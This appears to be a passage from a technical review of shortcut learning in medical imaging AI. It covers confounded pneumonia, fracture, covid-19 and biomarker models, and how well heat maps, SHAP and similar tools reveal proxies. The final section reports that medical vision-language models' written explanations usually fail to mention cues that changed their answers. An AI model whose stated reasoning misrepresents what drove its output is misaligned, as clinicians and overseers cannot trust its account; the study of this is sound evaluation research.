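| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, the network did equally well on the hospitals it was trained on and on new ones. As the hospital became more predictive, the internal score rose and the score at Indiana generally fell. The Indiana figures are imprecise, and even the confidence intervals around 0.641 and 0.732 overlap, but the rise in the internal scores is much larger than chance would explain.

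The drop in accuracy between real hospitals has other possible causes. Mount Sinai images were labeled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sources. Most of Mount Sinai's images also came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Even a network that had learned only about lungs might have lost accuracy when the patients and the meaning of the label changed.

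### Hip fractures after matching patients on their care

Some of the same researchers then examined a single health system in more detail. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 Mount Sinai patients. About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. They used a network pretrained on everyday photographs to convert each X-ray into numerical features, then fitted simple models to a summary of those features.

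The image models predicted fracture and 19 other variables, all better than chance. The AUC was 0.78 for fracture, 1.00 for the model of scanner, 0.98 for the scanner's manufacturer, and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. A model given only such hospital variables predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, better than the image model. The AUC of 1.00 was for recognising the scanner from the image, but *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit for finding shortcuts, wrongly describes the study as showing that scanner identity predicts fracture perfectly.

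Badgeley and colleagues next checked whether the image model relied on these variables. They kept all 207 fracture images in the test set and paired each with a non-fracture image from a similar patient, making the matching stricter each time:

| How the researchers chose the non-fracture images | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
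| Also matched on hospital variables, such as scanner and order priority | 0.52 |

Matching does not remove fractures from the images, so a model that could detect broken bone would still have ranked the fracture images higher. This model did no better than chance, and its confidence interval, from 0.46 to 0.58, is consistent with at most a slight ability to detect fractures. Matching on age and sex alone, the more common precaution, would not have revealed the problem.

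The researchers, who were not trying to build the best possible detector, shrank the X-rays to 299 by 299 pixels, which can erase a fine fracture line, and had only 572 fracture images for training. When they repeated the test on a stronger network that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, the AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched patients. That network first located the hip joint and then processed it at a much higher resolution. It also had about twice as many training images, more carefully checked labels and patients from emergency departments only. The researchers had fewer variables for matching this time, so the test was less strict. Still, the result suggests that a network with good data and high-resolution images of the bone can learn to detect the fracture itself.

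When a model relies on patient and hospital variables, its predictions are also harder for doctors to use. Suppose a doctor already suspects a fracture because the patient is elderly and has just fallen. If the model's score is high for the same reasons and she treats it as separate evidence, she counts those reasons twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with a formula that combined the image model's score with patient information as if the two were independent. The formula reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together and 0.79 for patient information alone. The score therefore still helped, but double counting lost some of the available information.

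### Covid-19 detectors and cues outside the lungs

Early in the covid-19 pandemic, many research groups trained networks to detect the disease on chest X-rays. They often took the positive images from one collection and the negative images from another, so every difference between the collections also distinguished positive from negative images. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this near worst-case confounding.

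They reproduced the approach with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. In their second dataset, both kinds of image came from the Valencia region of Spain, but from separate collections. Networks trained on the first dataset scored highly on new images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the Valencian images. Networks trained on the Valencian images also did much worse on the first dataset, so drawing the images from one region had not solved the problem.

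DeGrave and colleagues considered two other explanations for the loss. Simpler models, which might have learned fewer shortcuts, lost as much performance. The positive labels might also have meant different things, since published figures tend to show obvious disease while the Valencian labels came from laboratory tests. But the loss persisted when the researchers counted a Valencian image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of covid-19.

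To see which cues the networks used, they combined three methods:

1. Heat maps estimated how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. They highlighted parts of the lungs, but also laterality markers, image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.
2. A generative network, which produces new images, learned to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but also changed markers, annotations and the brightness of the borders.
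3. The researchers edited X-rays by hand to test suspicious features. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, and moved a patient's shoulders to the top of the frame, where they usually appeared in positive images.

The methods compensate for each other's weaknesses. A heat map can mislead, and it shows where a cue is but not which of its features matter. The generative network shows how the two collections differ, but a detector might ignore some of those differences. DeGrave and colleagues therefore gave the altered images to the detectors, which usually changed their predictions to match. This confirmed that the detectors used at least some of the altered features, but it did not separate the effect of changes to the lungs from the effect of changes to the markers.

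The manual edits did separate them. Swapping the markers divided the predicted odds of covid-19 for the positive image by about 280 and multiplied the odds for the negative image by about a million. Moving the shoulders multiplied the odds by about 700. For comparison, the researchers made 1,000 similar edits with random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did. In each of the other two tests, the reported p-value implies that four random patches had a larger effect than the suspected cue. These results come from individual images, so they show that a marker can dominate a prediction but not how often this happens.

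Some shortcuts also worked in both datasets. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, even in images from new hospitals. If either is associated with covid-19 in both datasets, a detector that uses it will pass an external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, because half of that performance disappeared on external images and shortcuts probably explain some of the rest, but the researchers did not measure how much.

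Differences that people can't see, such as contrast settings, require a different approach because people can't swap features they haven't noticed. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to a single property, such as sharpness. If such a network can distinguish positive from negative images in a dataset, a model could use that property as a shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public covid-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Because a clean result covers only the properties tested, those three datasets could still contain shortcuts based on patient position or text, which *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* gives as typical examples.

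### Chest drains and rulers

A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. Zech and colleagues note that drains appear in many of the NIH images labelled as pneumothorax. A network may learn to detect the drain instead of the pneumothorax, because a drain is a bright, obvious line and the edge of a partly collapsed lung can be very faint. Cajas and colleagues list reliance on chest drains among the documented shortcuts in medical images.

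Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 X-rays that show a pneumothorax and 9,000 that don't. A drain is present in 800 of the first group and, for other reasons, in 90 of the second. A model that detects only drains has an AUC of 0.895 on the whole dataset. Among patients without a drain its AUC is 0.5, which is no better than chance, so like the sepsis alerts in the previous section, it doesn't help doctors before they have begun to act.

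Laterality markers differ between hospitals, but doctors all over the world treat a pneumothorax with a drain, so a model that relies on the drain could score the same 0.895 at another hospital. Zech and colleagues warn that such a model may generalise well and still have little clinical use. Portable scanners could cause the same problem for pneumonia models.

The rulers in photographs of skin lesions probably work in a similar way. A doctor has more reason to measure a lesion that worries her, so the ruler can be a sign that she was suspicious. A model that relies on the ruler would be little help to a patient who photographs a mole at home without one.

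Drains are still a reasonable clue for someone searching an archive for past cases of pneumothorax. Developers of a model for an emergency department can cover the drain or retrain the model on images without one, but only if they know the drain is there.

### When the proxy is part of the disease

Markers and drains are clearly separate from the disease. In cancer pathology, the proxy can be another property of the tumour itself.

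Many cancer treatments depend on biomarkers, which are molecular features of a tumour such as gene mutations. Laboratories normally measure them with genetic tests or special stains. Researchers hope to predict them from the H&E slides that pathologists already prepare for almost every tumour, which would be faster and cheaper. But biomarkers often occur together, and many are associated with the tumour's grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks, so a network can predict a biomarker by recognising something else that usually accompanies it.

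Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026), in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, examined how much this affects current models. They studied 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer and measured which biomarkers often or rarely occurred together in each group of patients. They then trained several kinds of network to predict individual biomarkers and tested them within subgroups, for example only among high-grade tumours. If a network recognises a mutation by the mutation's own effect on the tissue, its accuracy should not depend much on the subgroup, but accuracy often fell substantially in these tests.

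The main example is colorectal cancer. Microsatellite instability (MSI) is a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA, caused by faulty DNA repair. Tumours with high MSI often have a mutation in the gene BRAF, which is less common in stable tumours. BRAF predictions became much less accurate when the researchers separated patients by MSI status, as did MSI predictions when they separated patients by BRAF status.

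An invented group of 1,000 patients shows how this can happen:

| Tumours | Patients | With a BRAF mutation | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High MSI | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| Stable | 850 | 51 | 799 |

A network that detects MSI perfectly but cannot detect BRAF mutations has an AUC of 0.72 for predicting BRAF mutations. Within either row of the table, its AUC is 0.5.

The confusion matters because the treatments differ. Dawood and colleagues explain in the *Peer Review File* for their Nature Biomedical Engineering study that patients with high MSI often respond to drugs that help the immune system attack the tumour. For the common V600E mutation in BRAF, doctors use drugs that block the BRAF protein and related growth signals. In the invented group, 90 of the 150 patients whom the network flags for BRAF drugs do not have the mutation.

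The replies also include figures for TP53, a gene that is often mutated in cancer. For these tests, the researchers used TITAN, a large network pretrained on 330,000 slides and their pathology reports. They trained two models on TITAN's output for endometrial tumours from TCGA, then tested both on a separate collection, CPTAC.

| Model | TCGA, all tumours | TCGA, high-grade | CPTAC, all tumours | CPTAC, high-grade |
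|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts TP53 only | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Predicts several biomarkers together | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Moving from TCGA to CPTAC reduced the AUC more than restricting the analysis to high-grade tumours did. Dawood and colleagues attribute this to a weaker link between grade and TP53 mutations in CPTAC. The AUC of another of their models fell even further, from 0.70 among high-grade tumours in TCGA to 0.36 in CPTAC. The link with grade cannot fully explain that result, because a model that relied only on grade would score about 0.5 among tumours of the same grade. Some other association may have reversed between the collections, or there may have been too few patients for a reliable estimate.

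According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, the networks scored just over 80% on certain tasks, compared with about 75% for a baseline that used tumour grade alone. Pathologists already assess grade, so on those tasks the networks added only about five percentage points to what a doctor could infer from the existing report.

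A biological association can also fail for a particular type of tumour. *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* examined which tissue features a network used to predict hormone receptors in breast cancer. Most matched associations pathologists already knew. But mucinous tumours, which produce a lot of mucus, are usually receptor-positive, and the network classified most image patches from them as negative. The paper suggests that the network was trained on too few of these tumours, and that the stain used to produce the labels may vary in mucinous tissue.

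### Is a linked biomarker an error or useful evidence?

A statistician might not call the BRAF prediction an error. In the invented group, 40% of tumours with high MSI have the mutation, compared with 6% of stable tumours. A network that assigns these two probabilities is well calibrated, and ignoring MSI would make its predictions worse. Even the best prediction from a slide would probably use the association, and its AUC would probably also fall within the subgroups. The loss of accuracy that Dawood and colleagues found shows that the networks depend on linked features, but not that their predictions are wrong for the population as a whole.

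*Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a review of 110 studies, concludes that routine slides contain latent molecular information. This is compatible with the findings of Dawood and colleagues, because a slide can contain information about MSI without showing separately whether BRAF is mutated.

Dawood and colleagues object mainly to using such a network in place of a molecular test. A doctor who orders a BRAF test wants to know whether the patient's BRAF gene is mutated, not how common the mutation is in similar tumours. They accept the networks for research, for studies of old samples that laboratories can no longer test, and for deciding which patients to test first. In the longer term, they want models that learn causal relationships between biomarkers and tissue, though they have not yet built one.

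The three reviewers disagreed about how much the study had proved. One called the message important, perhaps critical, but asked whether the weakness was specific to the networks the researchers had chosen, since other groups had reported robust models that predict many biomarkers at once. The same reviewer doubted that cancer doctors would accept a 90% accurate prediction of hormone receptor status when a standard test was readily available. In response, the researchers added the TITAN experiments and stated more clearly that the networks should not replace molecular tests.

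The TITAN results answer only part of the first objection. Training on several biomarkers together did not remove the drop among high-grade tumours, so the problem is not limited to one design. But in CPTAC the joint model scored 0.74, considerably better than the 0.61 for the model trained on TP53 alone. *Assessing Genotype-Phenotype Correlations with Deep Learning in Colorectal Cancer* also found that a joint model matched and sometimes outperformed separate ones. Joint training may therefore make predictions more accurate without making them specific to one biomarker.

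Another reviewer argued that the results might reflect differences between the patient populations rather than biology. The reviewer also found little new in the machine learning, saw no clear clinical use and asked whether each subgroup contained enough training examples. The researchers repeated the breast cancer analysis on 717 white patients only. In this group, the AUC for the oestrogen receptor was 0.85 overall and 0.66 among grade 1 tumours, so race could not account for the drop. They also trained separate models for each grade, and the AUC for TP53 fell from 0.84 to about 0.73. This result is less convincing because each model had fewer patients to learn from and would probably have done somewhat worse anyway.

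The remaining reviewer thought the paper should be required reading in the field, but asked for a clearer explanation of the statistics and of how accurate a model must be before doctors can use it. The researchers declined to name a single threshold because it depends on the consequences of errors and on how doctors would use the prediction. The journal received only this reviewer's assessment of the revised paper before accepting the study, so readers of the published file cannot tell whether the new experiments satisfied the other two reviewers.

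A hospital would need to take care even if it used the network only to choose whom to test first. Dawood and colleagues recommend confirming the networks' predictions with a molecular test. In the invented group, testing the 150 flagged patients would correct all 90 false alarms. But 51 of the 111 patients with a BRAF mutation have stable tumours, which the network would not flag. If the hospital tested only flagged patients, it would miss 46% of the mutations. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the network gives every stable tumour the same score. The hospital would also have to test some unflagged patients to discover what it was missing.

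## Heat maps and feature attributions: what they reveal and miss

Developers usually examine image networks with post-hoc explanations such as heat maps, because these networks have no risk curves to read. Many of these explanations are feature attributions, which give each input a number for its share of the prediction. Heat maps highlighted the laterality markers in the pneumonia and covid-19 networks, and SHAP picked out the word "discharge" in surgeons' notes. In those cases the researchers already suspected a shortcut. These methods have done much worse in experiments where the viewer did not.

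### Gradient heat maps and Grad-CAM

The simplest heat map shows the size of the gradient $\partial s / \partial x_i$ for every pixel $x_i$, which is the rate at which the model's score $s$ changes when that pixel gets slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network computes all of these values.

A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it can miss a feature that the score depends on. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as a marker's brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 1. At a brightness of 0.9, the gradient is zero, although deleting the marker would lower the score to 0. Integrated gradients solves this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image to make the map less speckled. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals during the backward pass,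 which gives sharper pictures.

Grad-CAM works at the network's last convolutional layer, where a coarse grid of features has replaced the pixels. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, a 224 by 224 image becomes a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 features per cell. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the strength of feature $k$ in cell $(i,j)$, Grad-CAM first calculates a weight for each feature, its average gradient over the 49 cells:

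$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the weighted features in each cell:

$$L_{ij} = \max\left(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

Software stretches the 49 values of $L_{ij}$ over the original image, so each one covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. If a marker and the edge of a shoulder fall in the same block, the map cannot separate them. The formula also sets negative values to zero, so a region that wrongly lowers the predicted risk, as asthma did in the pneumonia models, stays blank.

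### Shapley values in a model with two inputs

SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs using a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ inputs, and let $v(S)$ be the average prediction when only the inputs in the set $S$ are fixed at the patient's values. The credit for input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

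The square bracket is the change in the prediction when input $i$ joins the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. The credit is therefore the average change over all orderings, and the credits add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction. With two inputs, the formula becomes

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

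An invented pneumonia model has two inputs, whether staff used a portable scanner and whether the lungs look cloudy. It ignores the lungs and predicts a 50% risk for every portable image and a 10% risk for every other image. Half of the patients have portable images and half have cloudy lungs. The two are correlated, since 80% of patients with cloudy lungs have portable images, and vice versa. One patient has both, so the model predicts a 50% risk for her, compared with an average of 30% across all patients.

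To calculate $v(S)$, the software must fill in the inputs that are not in $S$. It can take their values from patients chosen at random (interventional SHAP) or only from patients with the same values for the inputs in $S$ (conditional SHAP).

| | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction, nothing fixed | 30% | 30% |
| Only the scanner fixed | 50% | 50% |
| Only the cloudy lungs fixed | 30% | 42% |
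| Both fixed | 50% | 50% |
| **Credit for the scanner** | 20 points | 14 points |
| **Credit for the cloudy lungs** | 0 points | 6 points |

Because cloudy lungs make a portable scanner more likely, the conditional version gives almost a third of the credit to cloudiness, which the model does not use. A doctor who saw these values would conclude that the model was partly using the lungs. The interventional version describes this model correctly, but it can combine values from different patients that never occur together, and the model's predictions for those combinations may be arbitrary.

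Even the interventional version cannot show how credit should be divided. A second model might start from 10% and add 20 points for a portable scanner and 20 for cloudy lungs. It makes the same predictions as the first model for the 80% of patients who have both or neither, but each feature's credit for this patient is 10 points. As with the correlated curves of additive models, small training details can determine which model a developer gets.

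An attribution can be exactly right about a model without identifying a cause of the outcome. In the first model, the scanner's attribution of 20 points is correct, although the scanner does not cause pneumonia. In the invented hospital where intensive care protected patients with asthma, a model with asthma as its only input predicts a 7.4% risk of death for them, compared with an average of 10.8%. SHAP gives asthma −3.4 points, which is correct for the model, but asthma raised the risk of death at each level of care. SHAP cannot attribute any of the lower risk to intensive care because intensive care is not an input.

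For an additive model without pair terms, interventional SHAP in log odds gives each input exactly the value of its centred risk curve, so it adds nothing to the curves. SHAP is more useful for models that nobody can read. The exact formula takes a lot of computation, since 46 inputs have about 70 trillion subsets, so programs usually sample subsets or use arithmetic shortcuts. For images, they group pixels into patches. LIME, a related method, hides random patches and fits a small linear model to the resulting predictions.

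### From a highlighted region to a suspected proxy

*ExSum* (2022) illustrates the usual argument for attributions with a hypothetical covid-19 dataset in which most positive images come from one hospital and carry its watermark. An attribution method would give the watermark an abnormally high score, alerting people to the shortcut. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) cites real covid-19 detectors as a case where interpretability methods revealed confounding.

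The argument works only if the watermark lies apart from the lungs, the viewer realises that it is not a sign of disease, and a high score means that the network uses the watermark.

Checking whether a heat map is faithful to the network is difficult because nobody has an independent account of how the network works internally. One substitute is to compare the maps with radiologists' markings. According to Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time*, a study of seven widely used methods and ten conditions on X-rays found that the maps located disease less well than radiologists did. The maps may misrepresent the network, or they may correctly show that it relies on the wrong part of the image, which is what someone searching for a proxy wants to find out.

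### Planted signals that the viewer does not know about

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) avoided this ambiguity by planting signals in the training images. They used hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays for grading arthritis and photographs for recognising dog breeds. The signals were a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, and each appeared with only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

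To confirm that a network relied on a signal, the researchers added it to clean images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as reliant if more than 85% of those images moved to the signal's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did. They then compared each heat map with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. Their similarity score is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones, and they treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity. These are the results for images with the tag:

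| Method | Hand X-rays, reliant network | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, reliant network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag both for networks that relied on it and for networks that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map was even slightly closer to the ideal map when the network did not use the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

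A developer who does not suspect a tag may look only at images without one. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues used clean hand X-rays to compare the maps of networks that relied on the tag with those of normal networks. With guided backpropagation the similarity was 0.75, so the defect would be hard to see. With the other methods it was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. Those maps did differ, but a developer would need a normal network to compare against and would still have to work out what the difference meant. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to the study, found that explanations often contain substantial information about a network's reliance on artefacts, but in forms that people often cannot perceive.

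Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for deployment. Some saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a network responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. A control group saw only predictions. The researchers warned half of the participants about possible spurious signals. These are the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), for networks that relied on a signal:

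| Explanation | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV tended to reject the defective networks. Without a warning, all three explanations still lowered the median rating for these networks from 4 to 3. But unwarned participants who saw influential training images also gave normal networks a 3, so their lower rating may reflect general caution. The participants were judging dog photographs, and radiologists might be quicker to notice an odd patch on an X-ray.

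### Tags, bright lines and missing corners on chest X-rays

In *Right for the Wrong Reason* (2023), Sun, Koch and Baumgartner tested more methods, including SHAP, on a realistic medical task. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on X-rays from CheXpert, a large public dataset. Each training set contained one of three artefacts: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted dark area at the bottom of the image. The artefact appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images and in no negative ones.

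The test images had the same artefact in the same proportion, so the AUC rose as the contamination increased and almost reached 1 at 100%.

For each experiment, the researchers then selected up to 100 images whose predicted class changed when they added or removed the artefact. They calculated what share of the artefact's pixels were among the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution. Random attributions would give a share of about 0.1. They also checked whether the explanation changed when the prediction did.

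SHAP was the best post-hoc method. It detected tags extremely well but bright lines poorly, probably because one of its patches can cover a whole tag but not a long, thin line. The gradient-based methods, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, did poorly. Guided backpropagation highlighted the artefacts about as much for networks trained without them as for networks that relied on them, which matches the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found.

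Attri-Net, a network designed to be interpretable, had the most balanced results and was the only method to highlight the bright lines in a way people could understand. It generates a map for each disease and then predicts from that map with logistic regression, so the map is part of the calculation. However, the generator is a neural network, so a person can read only the last step.

Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking an existing black-box network. Their results support this for a visible artefact in a known place. They scored the maps by computer, using the exact location of each artefact. They did not test whether a person who did not know about the artefact would notice it, and they describe such experiments as the ultimate test.

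### Proxies without a place of their own

A planted tag is easy to spot on a heat map because it is confined to one corner. Zech and colleagues found that any one of 36 regions, on average, was enough to identify an image's hospital. If all 36 regions are interchangeable, the Shapley formula gives each less than 3% of the credit. The map would be pale across most of the image, even if the network relied entirely on the hospital.

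Other proxies lie where a doctor expects to see disease. A chest drain can run through the same part of the lung as a pneumothorax, and the tissue features of microsatellite instability are in the same tumour as a BRAF mutation. A heat map over the tumour would look right whether the network had recognised signs of the mutation or of the instability.

Inputs in a table have names, so a proxy such as the hour of a blood test gets its own attribution. The viewer still has to work out what the hour is a proxy for.

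### Pooling many maps around a named suspect

Adebayo and colleagues still recommend attribution maps, calculated on images that contain the suspected signal and for the class it might indicate. *ExSum* points out that a single map covers only one image, whereas a claim that a network relies on a watermark applies to every image that has one.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, propose a method called OSCAR that pools maps from a whole test set. It can detect proxies that people cannot see, such as subtle signs of a patient's sex. The steps for a network that detects pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, are:

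1. Train a baseline network for the same task on data in which effusion is equally common in men and women, and another network to predict sex.
2. Calculate Grad-CAM maps for the baseline network, the sex network and the network under audit on the same test images.
3. Divide each image into regions, rank the regions by importance, and take each region's median rank across all images.
4. Calculate how closely the audited network's ranking agrees with the sex network's, after removing the agreement that the baseline network explains.

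The last step uses a partial correlation. Suppose the rankings of the audited network and the sex network correlate at 0.6, and each correlates at 0.7 with the baseline ranking. The partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), or about 0.22, so most of the apparent agreement came from regions that any effusion detector would use.

The researchers tested OSCAR on CheXpert with an extreme sex imbalance in each group. Women accounted for 4,975 of the 5,000 training images with effusion, and men for 4,975 of the 5,000 without it. The partial correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92 for a ResNet-50 and between 0.76 and 0.80 for another network. It fell towards zero as the researchers made the training data more balanced. The ordinary correlation between the audited network and the sex network barely changed on these X-rays, so the test needed the baseline network.

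OSCAR also produces a map of the regions responsible for the agreement. To test whether these regions mattered, Achara and colleagues reduced their influence on the ResNet-50 and measured accuracy in the worst-performing group. On photographs of faces, where the network used gender to predict hair colour, this accuracy rose from 21% to 75%. On the chest X-rays it rose only from 26% to 30%, and in the other X-ray network it fell slightly. The researchers suggest that effusion does not occur in one fixed place, so a fixed map cannot target it well. OSCAR is thus better supported for detecting reliance on sex in chest X-rays than for locating it.

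OSCAR can only test for a confounder that the developer already suspects. It needs a record of that variable, such as sex, for each patient, and enough data to train a balanced baseline. It also assumes that the images are aligned, and its result is a correlation that depends on the quality of the underlying maps. Its significance test shuffles regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring regions in a Grad-CAM map have similar values, so the test may overstate the evidence.

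### Do explanations protect clinicians from a biased model?

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each participant was to see two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with a deliberately biased model's predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see image-based explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

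Without AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed this as follows:

| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

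The explanations recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost with the biased model (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is therefore possible, but a full recovery is very unlikely. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations clearly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a clinician who sees a highlighted bone cannot tell from that alone that the model used its density.

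Other studies have mostly tested whether adding explanations to a useful model helps its users. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps, but the second increase was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but participants saw only correct advice. An explanation that makes people more willing to follow advice would raise accuracy in that study but could cause harm when the advice is based on a proxy.

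### Heat maps compared with average anatomy

Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words, pose the same problem. Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared heat maps from four such models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5) with regions that radiologists had marked on chest X-rays. The MICCAI 2026 conference on medical imaging accepted the study, according to The New Indian Express article *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see*.

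The researchers also compared the maps with anatomical templates, which show where a finding usually occurs. Suppose fluid collects at the base of the lung in 90 of 100 X-rays. A template that always highlights the base is right 90 times without using the images, so maps that are also right 90 times don't show that the model can find fluid. The other ten images are more informative because the template gets them wrong.

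A Russian press report, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты*, says that in typical cases the models' maps were no more accurate than the templates. Only MAIRA-2 and MedGemma located findings from the image itself, and only in atypical cases. Neither press report gives the size of these differences.

Syed Faizan, the study's principal investigator, told The New Indian Express that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heat map. Removing the diagnostic information made the maps less accurate. If he is right, a model could recognise a pneumothorax by its chest drain but highlight the part of the chest where the air usually collects, so the map would hide the model's use of the drain as a proxy.

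In a separate test on 124 cases, two radiologists rated MedGemma's maps higher than MAIRA-2's, although MAIRA-2's overlapped better with the marked regions. The researchers suggest that a broader map can be more useful clinically because radiologists also examine the area around an abnormality. Radiologists' ratings are a poor guide to whether a map shows what the model relied on, which is what someone looking for a proxy needs to know.

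The weakness extends beyond these four models. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* found that eight medical models often failed to base their answers on the relevant part of the image, although earlier work had shown that such models can do so with everyday photographs. Better attribution methods may help. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that its method, MedFocus, substantially outperformed existing ones, though some of its maps covered the right anatomical region but were too broad to locate the abnormality.

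### Written reasoning as an explanation

A vision-language model can also explain its answer in words. The explanation can be less ambiguous than a heat map because it can name the drain or the hospital tag. But the model generates the explanation in the same way as the answer, and nothing guarantees that it describes how the model reached that answer.

In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues tested six models by inserting cues into the text or the image and checking whether the written explanations credited them. Proprietary models scored 25.0% and open-source models 1.4%, although some open-source models answered just as accurately. Even the proprietary models' explanations apparently left out the cue most of the time. Cues in the image changed the explanations less than cues in the text, which is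 discouraging for anyone relying on explanations to mention a scanner or marker visible in the image.

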